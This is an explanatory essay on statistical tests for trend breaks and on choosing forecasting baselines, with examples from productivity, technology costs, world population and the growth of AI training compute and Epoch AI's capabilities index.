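Growth rates vary from year to year, so any two periods will differ somewhat even if nothing lasting has changed. Tests for a trend break estimate how often ordinary fluctuations alone would produce a difference as large as the one in the data. That estimate depends on how the fluctuations behave, how the researcher chose the break date, and which alternatives to a break they considered.

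### Testing a date chosen in advance

The simplest case is a date that someone picked before looking at the data. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, describes the standard method, the Chow test:

1. Fit one line to the whole series, square each error, and add up the squares. Call the total S.
2. Split the series at the chosen date, fit a separate line to each part, and add up the squared errors in the same way. Call these totals S₁ and S₂.
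3. Calculate

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

where n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients that may change at the break. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the formula compares the improvement with the size of the errors that remain. If F is larger than chance would produce 5 percent of the time, the researcher rejects the idea that nothing changed.

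Suppose growth averages 2 percent for 20 years and 3 percent for the next 20, and individual years typically differ from the average by 2 points. Only the average can change, so k = 1. Separate averages leave squared errors totaling 152, and a single average leaves 162, so F = 10 / (152/38) = 2.5. The 5 percent threshold is 3.84 in a long series and slightly higher in a short one. So even if growth rose by half for two decades, the break wouldn't be significant, even with the right date named in advance. Reaching the threshold would take about 31 years on each side of the break.

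The same calculation helps explain why shifts in American productivity growth are hard to establish. If yearly growth again varies by about 2 percentage points, the fall in growth of output per person after 1973, from 2.50 to 1.82 percent, gives an F-statistic of only 1.3. The fall in growth of output per hour, from 3.3 to 1.6 percent, gives about 8.5, well above the threshold.

A test for a break can give a significant result even when the chosen date is wrong. Zivot simulated 200 observations whose average rose halfway through. Testing for a break at the midpoint gave an F-statistic of 377, but testing at one quarter and three quarters of the way through gave 13 and 11, which are still far above what chance would produce.

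### Searching for the date

People usually pick a break date because the graph seems to bend there, which amounts to testing many dates and reporting the best one. Ten independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm about 40 percent of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so they aren't independent, and the correct threshold is harder to work out.

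The econometrician Donald Andrews solved this by treating the search as part of the test. The researcher calculates F at every candidate date and compares the largest value with the largest that a series without a break would produce. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews 2003) gives corrected thresholds, under which F has to reach 8.68 instead of 3.84 when one coefficient can change. The estimated change must then be about 2.9 times its standard error rather than 2. In the example above, that would require about 70 years of data on each side of the break. The fall in output per hour, with an F of 8.5, would be significant if the researcher had chosen 1973 in advance, but would fall just short of the threshold if they had found the date by searching.

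The threshold depends on how much of the series the researcher searches. The threshold of 8.68 applies to a search that leaves out the first and last 15 percent of the series, because a few observations are not enough to establish a new growth rate. If the researcher has a good reason to search only between 40 and 60 percent of the way through, the threshold is 6.40.

The econometrician Bruce Hansen (not Robin Hanson of the growth modes) points out in *Structural Breaks* (2012) that the years excluded at the end of a record, such as the last 15 of a hundred, are critical for forecasting. He applied one of the special tests for the end of a series to American GDP and found no clear change in the three years to 2011. But a few years of data can reveal only a large change. The same problem affects tests for recent breaks in AI, such as the one Epoch AI reports in its capabilities index.

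Even the corrected thresholds can be too low. Hansen looked for a break in a model for forecasting American GDP, with seven coefficients and quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest test statistic was 27. Under Andrews's method, the chance of a value that large without a break is 0.8 percent. Hansen then simulated GDP data without a break, keeping the model's explanatory variables unchanged, and repeated the search on each simulated series. A statistic that large appeared in 10.6 percent of the simulations, so the original result was not significant even at the 10 percent level.

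He also tried to date the supposed break, and his best estimate was the end of 1980. One method gave a 90 percent confidence interval from 1979 to 1982, while another, designed to remain reliable when breaks are small, gave 1981 to 2011. The second interval covers most of the last three decades of the record and excludes the best estimate, so a chart with a vertical line at 1980 would hide how uncertain the date is.

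### Finding several breaks

If a series has two breaks, a test that allows only one may find neither. This is most likely when the growth rate changes and then changes back, roughly as it did for American output per hour in 1973 and 1995. A single break can't separate the slow middle period from the faster growth on both sides, so the average growth rates before and after the break look similar.

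Trying every combination of break dates soon becomes impractical because the number of combinations grows quickly. Three breaks can split a series of 100 years in 156,849 ways, but the series contains only 5,050 possible unbroken stretches. *Computation and Analysis of Multiple Structural Change Models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) describes a method that uses this to find the best combination efficiently. The method calculates the squared errors for each stretch once, then combines the results for shorter parts of the series to solve longer ones. For example, once it has found the best way to divide the first 60 years in two, it can reuse that result for every combination whose third stretch begins in year 61.

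Adding breaks always improves the fit, which makes it hard to choose how many to allow. In their survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, Casini and Perron (2018) recommend starting with a test of no breaks against any number up to a limit, such as five. If that test finds evidence of breaks, the researcher can check whether each further break improves the fit by more than chance would. Starting with a test for only one break is riskier, because it may miss a pair of breaks that offset each other and end the search too early.

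An alternative is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each number the model has to estimate:

BIC = n × ln(squared errors / n) + p × ln(n)

Here p is the number of estimated quantities, and a lower score is better. With 100 observations, each quantity adds 4.6 to the score. If a break adds two of them, a new growth rate and a date, it has to cut the sum of squared errors by about 9 percent to lower the score. According to Casini and Perron, simulations suggest that repeated testing estimates the number of breaks better than criteria like the BIC do. But the BIC can compare a broken line with a hyperbola, which the Chow test can't do, and that comparison matters more for long-run growth. The BIC ranks only the curves included in the comparison.

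The Bai–Perron method can't fit a trend whose slope changes without a jump in level, according to documentation from Estima, a statistical software company. When researchers apply the method to the logarithm of output, they therefore have to allow a jump at every trend break. They can avoid this by testing growth rates instead of levels, because a trend break then becomes a change in average growth.

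### Broken trends and random walks

All of these methods rely on assumptions about what happens after a shock. If output fluctuates around a fixed trend, it eventually returns to the trend after a recession. In a random walk with drift, output grows by some average amount each year plus a random shock, and each shock changes the level permanently. Economists call this property a "unit root". A unit root makes long forecasts much less certain. If yearly shocks are typically 2 percent, output that follows a random walk will typically be 10 percent from its expected level after 25 years, while output that returns to a trend will be off by no more than its usual fluctuation.

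Perron (1989) showed in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* that a broken trend can be mistaken for a random walk. If a single straight line is fitted to a trend that becomes steeper halfway through, the data lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. These long runs on one side of the line resemble a random walk, so the standard tests can't rule one out, however long the series is.

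Perron then repeated the tests while allowing for one break. In a widely used set of 14 American economic series, he allowed for a sudden change in level at the 1929 crash and rejected a random walk for 11. For quarterly output after the Second World War, he allowed for a change in slope at the 1973 oil shock and again rejected a random walk. He concluded that only those two shocks had lasting effects and that everything else was fluctuation around a trend.

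This supports a baseline of straight lines with rare breaks, but only if the shocks of 1929 and 1973 came from outside the process that generates ordinary shocks. Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected to that assumption and estimated the break date from the data instead. Their objection is strong because Perron already knew what had happened in 1929 and 1973 when he chose his dates. His reading of 1929 also fits poorly with American output per person, which returned to its earlier trend after the Depression.

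The opposite mistake is to find breaks in noise. Suppose each year's growth carries over 80 percent of the previous year's deviation from the average. A year of high growth then tends to be followed by others, and the run can look like a new growth regime. Over a long period, the estimate of average growth is about three times as uncertain as it would be with independent years, so the correct F is about a ninth of what the Chow formula gives. If the formula gives an F of 9, enough to pass Andrews's threshold, the correct value is about 1.

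O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, find that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when the explanatory variables are very persistent or when the size of the fluctuations changes. The second problem applies to American GDP. Hansen found a clear drop in its volatility in 1983, when the variance of his model's errors fell from 14.8 to 4.9. O'Reilly and Whelan instead calculate thresholds by simulating series that share these features but have no break, and report that this works well in a wide range of cases.

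Some tests for a change of slope also remain valid whether or not the series is a random walk. Casini and Perron describe one that fits the model once to the level of the series and once to its yearly changes, then gives more weight to whichever version suits the data better. Such a test is a better choice than the plain Chow test for long-run output, because nobody can be sure how persistent the shocks to output are.

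*The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Ben-David and Papell, 1994) applied the idea of a broken trend to long GDP series from several countries. Most of the countries grew fairly steadily for several decades until output suddenly dropped, then grew at roughly double their earlier rate for many decades. Standard growth theory predicts that growth will speed up after a war or a depression and slow once the economy returns to its old path, but in most of these countries the slowdown did not occur.

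If an economy growing by 2 percent a year lost 20 percent of its output and then grew by 4 percent a year, it would return to its old path in about 11 years. Decades of fast growth beyond that point look like a trend break rather than a recovery. Such growth is better evidence for separate regimes than anything in the American record, though it doesn't show that the fast regime was permanent. Countries far behind the United States could keep catching up long after they had passed their own old trend, and the later slowdown in all the G7 countries suggests that part of the gain was temporary.

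### When a smooth curve looks like a break

The tests so far compare a straight line with a broken one. If the true path is a smooth curve, a broken line will often fit much better than a straight one, and the test will indicate a break that never happened.

The hyperbola y = 1/(1 − 0.03t) starts at 1 and reaches 10 in year 30. Its growth, measured as the change in the natural logarithm, averages 3.6 percent a year in the first decade, 5.6 percent in the second and 13.9 percent in the third. Fitting two straight lines to the logarithm of y, with one point per year and the break date chosen for the best fit, puts the break between years 21 and 22. Growth is 4.6 percent a year before the break and 14.8 percent after. The sum of squared errors is 92 percent smaller than with a single line, and the F statistic is 164. Andrews's thresholds don't strictly apply to a trending series, but 164 is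 far above any reasonable threshold. The test correctly rejects constant growth, but the curve is smooth, and the break appears only because two straight lines were fitted to it.

More data would help to distinguish the two, in several ways:

- *The date moves.* If the record stops in year 20, the best break is around year 12, with growth rising from about 3.7 to 6 percent. With ten more years, it is around year 21. The estimated date of a real break should settle down as new data arrive.
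- *Growth changes within each segment.* A broken line implies constant growth on either side of the break. On the hyperbola, yearly growth rises from 3 to about 8 percent before the supposed break and reaches 26 percent in the last year.
- *The forecasts separate.* The broken line puts y at about 12 in year 32, while the hyperbola reaches 25.

This example has no noise, and growth accelerates almost to the point of divergence. In real data, fluctuations can hide the changes within each segment for decades. Observations from well before the supposed break are then especially useful, which is why the dispute over world history depends so much on data from the farming era.

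In a similar case, Zivot simulated a coefficient that drifted by a small random amount at each step, so it changed constantly but never broke. Searching for a single break still gave an F statistic of 113, with the supposed break about two fifths of the way through the sample.

Another check is to plot 1/y. For a hyperbola with B = 1, the plot is a straight line falling to zero, while a sudden change in growth appears as a kink. (For other positive values of B, the same check uses 1/y^B.) Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, applies this to Angus Maddison's output estimates. He argues that economists have mistaken hyperbolas for long stagnation followed by a sudden takeoff. His plot for the world is roughly straight from the year 1000 to 1955, then bends toward slower growth. He finds no kink around the industrial revolution, even in Western Europe.

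The method can reveal a change, since Nielsen's plot for Africa has a sharp kink around 1820. But it provides only weak evidence that the industrial revolution made no difference. Taking the reciprocal magnifies errors when output is small and shrinks them when it is large. If the curve's prediction is 20 percent too high, the reciprocals differ by 0.17 when output is 1 but by less than 0.002 when output is 100. A departure from the curve in the nineteenth century, when output was already large, is therefore much harder to see than one of the same percentage in the Middle Ages. Maddison's series also has no world estimates between the years 1 and 1000 or between 1000 and 1500, so the early part of the line rests on very few points. Nielsen's curve misses the estimate for the year 1 by 77 percent.

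### Measuring jumps in years of progress

Finding a jump requires a forecast of where the level would otherwise have been. The research group AI Impacts (2015) extends the past trend to the date of a new record, then asks how many more years the old rate of progress would have taken to reach it. For an exponential trend,

jump in years = ln(new record / expected level) / past growth rate

A device that doubles a record overnight delivers about 35 years of progress at once if the record had been growing by 2 percent a year, but only about two years of progress if it had been growing by 35 percent a year.

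Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate makes them comparable across technologies, but the result depends heavily on how slow progress was before. In 1803, a balloon raised the altitude record from 4,000 to 7,280 metres. This counts as a jump of 1,693 years because the record had barely moved for most of history. In 1957, a rocket launched pellets to about 5,000 times the altitude that a V-2 had reached in 1944, but this counts as a jump of only 35 years because rockets had already made such fast progress.

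In results last updated in 2021, AI Impacts counted 88 jumps of more than ten years in the 38 metrics it checked, including 39 of more than a century. Many depended on exactly how the researchers extended the old trend. Only 14 of the jumps over a century were robust, and they occurred in 12 metrics. Ten events caused all 14, since one event can appear in several metrics. The table lists some of the jumps.

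| Event | Metric | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Columbus's second voyage, 1493 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 1,465 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
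| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Most of these jumps came from a new method or physical principle rather than a better version of the old one. Large jumps appeared in 11 of the 16 metrics that tracked a single feature of a product, but in none of the six that were proxies for overall performance. Nuclear weapons, for example, released far more energy for their weight than earlier explosives but were not clearly more cost-effective. Six metrics are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern gives some reason to expect fewer jumps in broad measures such as economic output than in individual abilities.

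AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the two AI records it studied, the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition. In image recognition, a program called AlexNet won a 2012 competition and helped start the current interest in neural networks. AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with, so that result is weak evidence about the longer trend.

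Jumps sometimes came with trend breaks. After the printing press, the doubling time for book production fell from 104 to 43 years. Superconducting temperatures rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year around it. But airspeed records rose about eight times as fast after a jump equal to only 19 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the size of a jump is a poor predictor of growth afterward.

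The number of jumps also depends on the assumed baseline. Someone who expects smooth acceleration will see fewer jumps in the same history than someone who expects steady growth. AI Impacts found 17 jumps of between 10 and 100 years in two measures of Royal Navy warship size when it assumed linear or exponential trends, but none of more than 10 years when it assumed a hyperbolic trend. The same change of baseline cuts the jump for the steamship Great Eastern from about 400 years to between 11 and 13.

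A new technology's chance of a large jump is probably lower than the one in three suggested by 12 metrics in 38. AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, and even offered a bounty for suggestions, so it describes its frequencies as a "loose upper bound" for similar trends. The figures also cover whole records, many of them centuries long. If the average record were 150 years, for example, 14 large jumps in 38 metrics would be one per metric about every 400 years, or about a 2.5 percent chance per decade.

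## Which baselines have forecast best

A curve can fit a whole record closely and still forecast badly, so a fairer test is to fit it to the early data and score its forecasts against the later data. Yearly records of technology costs allow thousands of these tests, but world output allows few because its early estimates are centuries apart.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that a random walk with drift forecast technology costs more accurately on average than a straight line fitted to the logarithms of past costs, especially over short horizons. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. Their random walk forecast averages the last m yearly changes in the logarithm of cost and extends that rate from the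 latest cost. The straight-line forecast starts from the fitted line instead. If solar panels currently cost 30 percent more than the line predicts, the line forecast closes that gap at once, while the random walk forecast carries it forward.

Such a forecast goes wrong because new shocks accumulate and because the estimated drift is never exactly right. For a forecast τ years ahead, before any correction for autocorrelation,

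error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from the error in the drift, which the forecaster repeats every year, so this term grows with the square of the horizon. The table gives the variance in multiples of K².

| Horizon | 5 past changes | 10 past changes | 40 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.03 |
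| 10 years | 30 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 30 years | 210 | 120 | 52.5 |

Extra history hardly helps with next year's forecast, but it matters a lot over thirty years. If yearly shocks are typically 2 percent, the typical error after ten years is about 9 percent with ten past changes and 7 percent with forty. After thirty years, the typical error is about 22 percent with ten past changes and 14 percent with forty.

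Farmer and Lafond tested the formula using only five past changes for each forecast, so that even short records could supply many forecasts. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute the excess to autocorrelation, the tendency of an unusually good year to be followed by another good one. However, matching the errors required an autocorrelation of 0.63, on a scale where zero means none, while their average estimate from the records was 0.25. Some of the excess may therefore have another source, such as trend breaks, which the model leaves out.

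With the larger amount of autocorrelation, a ten-year forecast of transistor costs has a typical error of about threefold. That is small compared with the forecast 150-fold fall, which is based on costs having fallen at a natural-log rate of 50 percent a year. The direction is less certain for technologies whose costs fall more slowly. Solar panels had become about 10 percent cheaper each year, but Farmer and Lafond still gave a 5 percent chance that they would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

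The choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used the whole record to decide which technologies had improved, and dropped 13 that had not clearly done so, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Someone forecasting at the start of those records could not have known which to leave out. (Expert forecasts of nuclear power's cost in the United States were also too low, by about a factor of three, for several decades.) Even among the technologies they kept, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast. But in a comparison described in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, every method predicted slower cost reductions than occurred.

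### How much history to use

If the growth rate never changed, a forecaster should use all the data. Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors fell as they lengthened the window from 4 to 16 yearly changes, roughly as the formula predicts for a constant rate. They acknowledge several clear trend breaks in their data, but the breaks were not large or common enough to spoil the forecasts. Most of the records cover only 15 or 20 years, though, so this is weak evidence about windows of 50 or 100 years. Computing sped up over the long run, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

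A long window becomes costly when the growth rate has changed. Suppose it changed by d ten years ago. A forecaster who uses the last ten years sees only the new rate. One who uses forty years gives the old rate three quarters of the weight and misses the new rate by 0.75d every year. For a ten-year forecast, the expected squared errors are

- 20K² with the ten-year window
- 12.5K² + 56d² with the forty-year window

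The short window forecasts better if d is more than about 0.37K. For an economy whose growth typically varies by 2 percentage points, that is a change of 0.7 points, which is equal to its standard error. To be statistically significant, the change would have to be twice its standard error, or nearly three times if the researcher had searched for the date of the break. So it can be right to drop old data even when a break is well short of statistical significance. The advantage is smaller in practice, because a forecaster who doesn't know when the break happened will sometimes discard good data needlessly.

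Nordhaus's rates for computing allow a small test. The table shows yearly falls in the price of computation, in percent on the natural-log scale, as forecasts from different windows would have had them. (Nordhaus estimated these rates decades later, so forecasters at the time would have had rougher ones.)

| Forecast made in | Rate over last 10 years | Rate over last 40 years | Average of the two | Actual rate, next decade |
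|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 45 | 12 | 28 | 43 |
| 1965 | 43 | 22 | 33 | 36 |
| 1975 | 36 | 31 | 34 | 22 |
| 1985 | 22 | 37 | 29 | 74 |
| 1995 | 74 | 44 | 59 | 61 |
| Average miss | 18 | 22 | 15 | |

In 1955, the forty-year window still included three decades of mechanical calculators, so it would have predicted only a threefold improvement over the next ten years. The actual improvement was 74-fold. In 1985, forecasts from both windows failed badly because the break came after the period their data covered.

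The average of the two forecasts had a smaller typical miss than either one. Five forecasts from one series are too few to show that averaging works in general, but there is reason to expect it to help. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and the squared error of an average never exceeds the average squared error of the individual forecasts.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Farmer and Lafond use "Moore's law" for any steady exponential fall in cost over time. The main alternative is Wright's law, which comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant fraction each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. For solar panels, the fraction is about 23 percent.

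*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such rules by forecasting from past dates on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, but by so little that Farmer and Lafond describe it as roughly tied with Moore's. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison on 51 technologies. Wright's law was still only slightly better than Moore's, even with the actual production figures for the years ahead, which no real forecaster has.

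The two laws nearly coincide because production of most technologies grows roughly exponentially. Write r for the growth rate of cumulative production and ω for the percentage fall in cost that goes with each 1 percent of extra cumulative production. Wright's law then gives

yearly fall in cost = ω × r

For solar panels, the Wright's law exponent ω is 0.38, and cumulative production grows at a rate r of 31.8 percent a year on the natural-log scale. Multiplying the two gives a fall in cost of 12.1 percent a year, which matches the fall measured directly. Annual production can be erratic, but one bad year barely changes the cumulative total. If r stays constant, Wright's law predicts the same exponential fall in cost as Moore's law.

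The two laws give different forecasts when production growth speeds up or slows down. If growth in cumulative solar production halved, Wright's law would put the cost after ten years at 55 percent of today's, and Moore's law at 30 percent. Choosing between them requires knowing the direction of causation. Making more panels may teach manufacturers to make them cheaply, but cheaper panels also sell better, which would produce the same correlation. Some evidence favors Moore's law. Lafond and colleagues cite research on technologies whose costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

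Moore's law is also easier to use as a baseline because it doesn't require a forecast of production. Wright's law suits conditional questions, such as how much a subsidy would lower costs, provided that increased production actually causes costs to fall.

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work on time-series models of cost and performance. Some of the same researchers have since studied adoption, which can't grow exponentially forever because a market fills up. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) fits S-curves to 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. When tested on later data, the central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual values, even decades ahead and starting from only 5 percent adoption.

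That is impressive, but the database includes only technologies that became mature. Someone looking at a new product doesn't know whether it will follow the whole curve or where it will level off. The forecast ranges are also wide. For solar power in 2050, Wagenvoort and colleagues give a 90 percent interval of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold range.

### A population curve that diverges in 2026

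None of these tests measures how well an accelerating curve forecasts over many decades. The best case for scoring one is the population forecast that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published in *Doomsday* in 1960. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that they fitted their curve to 24 estimates of world population between the years 0 and 1958, and found a B of about 1. With B = 1, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity, and population doubles each time the remaining years halve.

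From 1960 to 1994, the accelerating curve forecast population much better than constant growth did. In 1994, halfway to the date of divergence, actual population was above the curve. Extending the average growth rate of 1900 to 1960, about 1 percent a year, would have predicted 4.3 billion people for 1994, about a quarter too few.

The curve then failed completely, and *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the model, dates the departure to around 2000. To stay on the curve, population would have had to grow about 44-fold from 1994 to February 2026, to more than 200 billion. The actual figure that month was just over 8.3 billion, according to Selecciones (2026), a Mexican magazine citing United Nations data. Constant growth from 1960 gives 6 billion for 2026 at 1 percent a year, and 12 billion at 2.1 percent, the peak rate of the late 1960s. Both are wrong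 by less than half of the actual figure.

Growth rates showed the departure from the curve much earlier than the population total did. In 1968, the curve implied growth of 1.7 percent, and actual growth was 2.1 percent. By 1980, the curve implied 2.1 percent and rising, but growth averaged 1.8 percent over the following decade. Yet in 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Population had started above the curve and grown quickly in the 1960s, so the total stayed above the curve for years after the growth rate had fallen below it.

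Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed only that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Time's report from the period, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, lists assumptions such as no nuclear war and an unlimited food supply. But a baseline is also a conditional claim, so it is reasonable to score their curve as a baseline. The accelerating curve beat the obvious exponential for a third of a century, but its later errors were far larger than any the exponential made.

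### A thousandfold improvement by 2030

The second dated forecast is about computing. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, adds a new graphics card to Kurzweil's plot of computing speed per dollar. The card, AMD's $270 RX 7600, did 21.4 trillion operations a second. The author fitted an accelerating curve by eye and got a doubling time of 0.93 years that shrank every year. Extending that curve to 2030 gave roughly a 1,000-fold improvement, compared with about 10-fold on an ordinary exponential.

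One author, following Kurzweil's argument about successive technologies, argues that a trend fitted only to graphics chips will miss whatever replaces them. The author adds that ten-year exponential forecasts made over the past century would have been consistently wrong.

Nordhaus's rates don't support that claim. In the table above, extending the latest decade's rate overestimated progress in four cases out of five. The 1,000-fold figure is also higher than the curve it is based on implies. A doubling time of 0.93 years gives about 180-fold growth in seven years, and Kurzweil's equation, in which growth accelerates, gives about 260-fold. The author called the figure rough but thought anything below 100-fold unlikely.

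About three of the seven years have passed, and the exponential forecast has been much closer so far. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar spent on AI chips rose by 49 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, or 3.3-fold in total. Spread evenly over seven years, a 10-fold improvement would have reached 2.7-fold by then, and a 1,000-fold improvement would have reached 19-fold. The comparison is loose, because Epoch AI averages over all AI chips sold, while the post tracks the best value available. But performance per dollar would now have to quadruple every year to reach 1,000-fold by the start of 2030. At 49 percent a year, the seven-year total would be about 16-fold.

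Commenters raised most of the relevant objections at the time:

- *The trend was already slowing.* A former chip designer used Wikipedia's list of cheap hardware to time successive 100-fold improvements. They took 6 years from 1997, then 9, then 11. The last of these is 52 percent a year, very close to what Epoch AI later measured.
- *Chips face physical limits.* Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The author replied that the curve concerns price, which can fall without faster chips.
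- *Cheaper chips can go only so far.* One commenter cited reports that 80 to 90 percent of the price of Nvidia's chips was profit. Removing that would make them five to ten times cheaper, but only once. Another pointed out that the estimate left out costs such as research, and that AMD, which made the card on the chart, had an operating profit of only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion.
- *The figures mix kinds of arithmetic.* The post's table lists Nvidia's RTX 4090 at 83 trillion 8-bit operations a second. According to one commenter, that is its speed at more precise arithmetic, and its 8-bit speed is about eight times higher, enough to create a false jump on the chart.

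Another commenter asked how the model would do in a backtest, but the post doesn't include one. Kurzweil's published equation, fitted to data up to about 2000, allows a rough backtest. For 2023 it predicts 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000, while $1,000 worth of the AMD card gives about 8 × 10^13. Allowing for inflation and some doubt about whether the units match, the curve was roughly 100 times too high. A plain exponential that kept the curve's growth rate in 2000 would also have been too high, but only by a factor of 10 to 20.

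### A procedure for choosing a baseline

These results suggest a way of working that doesn't require settling which curve is true.

1. **Match the window to the horizon.** In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the error from the estimated growth rate equals the error from future shocks when the window is as long as the horizon, and is larger when the window is shorter. A thirty-year forecast therefore needs at least thirty years of data if they exist, while five or ten will do for next year. Temporary swings, like the fast American growth after 1995, are another reason for this rule. If a known event changed how the series grows, as electronics did for computing, it is better to start the window there and accept the wider error.

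2. **Test several curves on data they have not seen.** The candidates should include an exponential, an accelerating curve and an S-curve, and the hidden period should be about as long as the forecast. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a comparison of nine methods scored on their forecasts for 2017 to 2019. Three years is enough to catch a method that follows noise, but far too short to tell an exponential from a hyperbola. Trying more curves, as Epoch AI did with eight for its capabilities index, can't make up for a short record. The population forecast also shows why it is worth scoring the growth rate along with the level.

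3. **Average the forecasts on a logarithmic scale.** The ordinary average of 10-fold and 1,000-fold is 505-fold, so the higher forecast decides the result almost alone. Averaging the logarithms gives 100-fold, or 32-fold if the accelerating curve gets only a quarter of the weight because of its poor record. A curve that reaches infinity before the target date can't go into any average. Its weight has to count as a probability of very fast growth.

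4. **Add an explicit chance of a break.** Averaging curves doesn't cover a change that none of them contains. Computing had two large breaks between 1850 and 2006 and arguably one more since, or about a 16 percent chance per decade.

The last step changes some parts of a forecast much more than others. If performance per dollar grows by 49 percent a year, it rises 54-fold in ten years. Suppose there is also an 8 percent chance that the logarithmic growth rate doubles halfway through, which would make the increase about 400-fold, and an 8 percent chance that progress stops there, which would make it about 7-fold. The median forecast is still 54-fold, but the mean rises to 78-fold, entirely because of the faster path. Two forecasters who agree on all these probabilities could seem to disagree about the trend if one published the median and the other the mean, so it is safer to report the three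 outcomes and their probabilities than a single figure.

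## Trend breaks in AI compute and capabilities

The longest record of progress in AI is of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each system. In 2018, OpenAI dated a break in this trend to 2012 and estimated that training compute for the largest systems had doubled every 3.4 months since then. Sevilla and others (2022) dated the break to around 2010 and found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before it and about every 6 months after.

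The two dates are close, but the growth rates differ greatly. Doubling every 3.4 months is 11.5-fold growth a year, while doubling every 6 months is only fourfold. Later data fit the slower rate better. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable at any given time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months. It has risen about 10,000-fold in total, but would have risen more than a million-fold at OpenAI's rate of doubling every 3.4 months.

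Most of this growth comes from bigger budgets. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, so cheaper computation accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4. If budgets stayed constant, training compute would double about every 23 months, close to the pace before 2010.

The largest training runs also use a growing share of the world's AI chips, whose total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If training compute and chip capacity kept growing at their current rates, the largest run's share would rise by half every year, or tenfold in under six years. Growth in training compute must eventually slow to that of the chip stock, though Epoch AI expects the current trends to continue through 2030.

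### Turning benchmarks into one score

Capabilities are harder to chart than compute because tests of AI systems, known as benchmarks, have a floor and a ceiling. A model that is far too weak for a benchmark scores 0 percent and one that is far too strong scores 100 percent, and new models often go from one to the other within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale by assuming that

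score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-curve running from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If α is 1, a model with capability one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent, and one two units above scores 88 percent.

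The method finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume any particular trend over time.

Epoch AI uses a version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

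### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a trend break in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record. In the best fit, the record rises by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterward.

The evidence for a change is fairly good, but the size and date of the change are uncertain. Two lines have a better BIC score than one, and they also did better in about 80 percent of trials in which Epoch AI resampled the data. The 90 percent intervals run from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

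The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. But OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the end of that interval. The method may explain the mismatch. The two lines have to meet, so they can't show a jump and can only approximate one by starting the steep line early. With these slopes, a jump of about 3 points in September would move the apparent break back to April. A jump of this size is plausible, because o1-mini scored 4 points above the previous record.

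Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the record score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while the best non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year.

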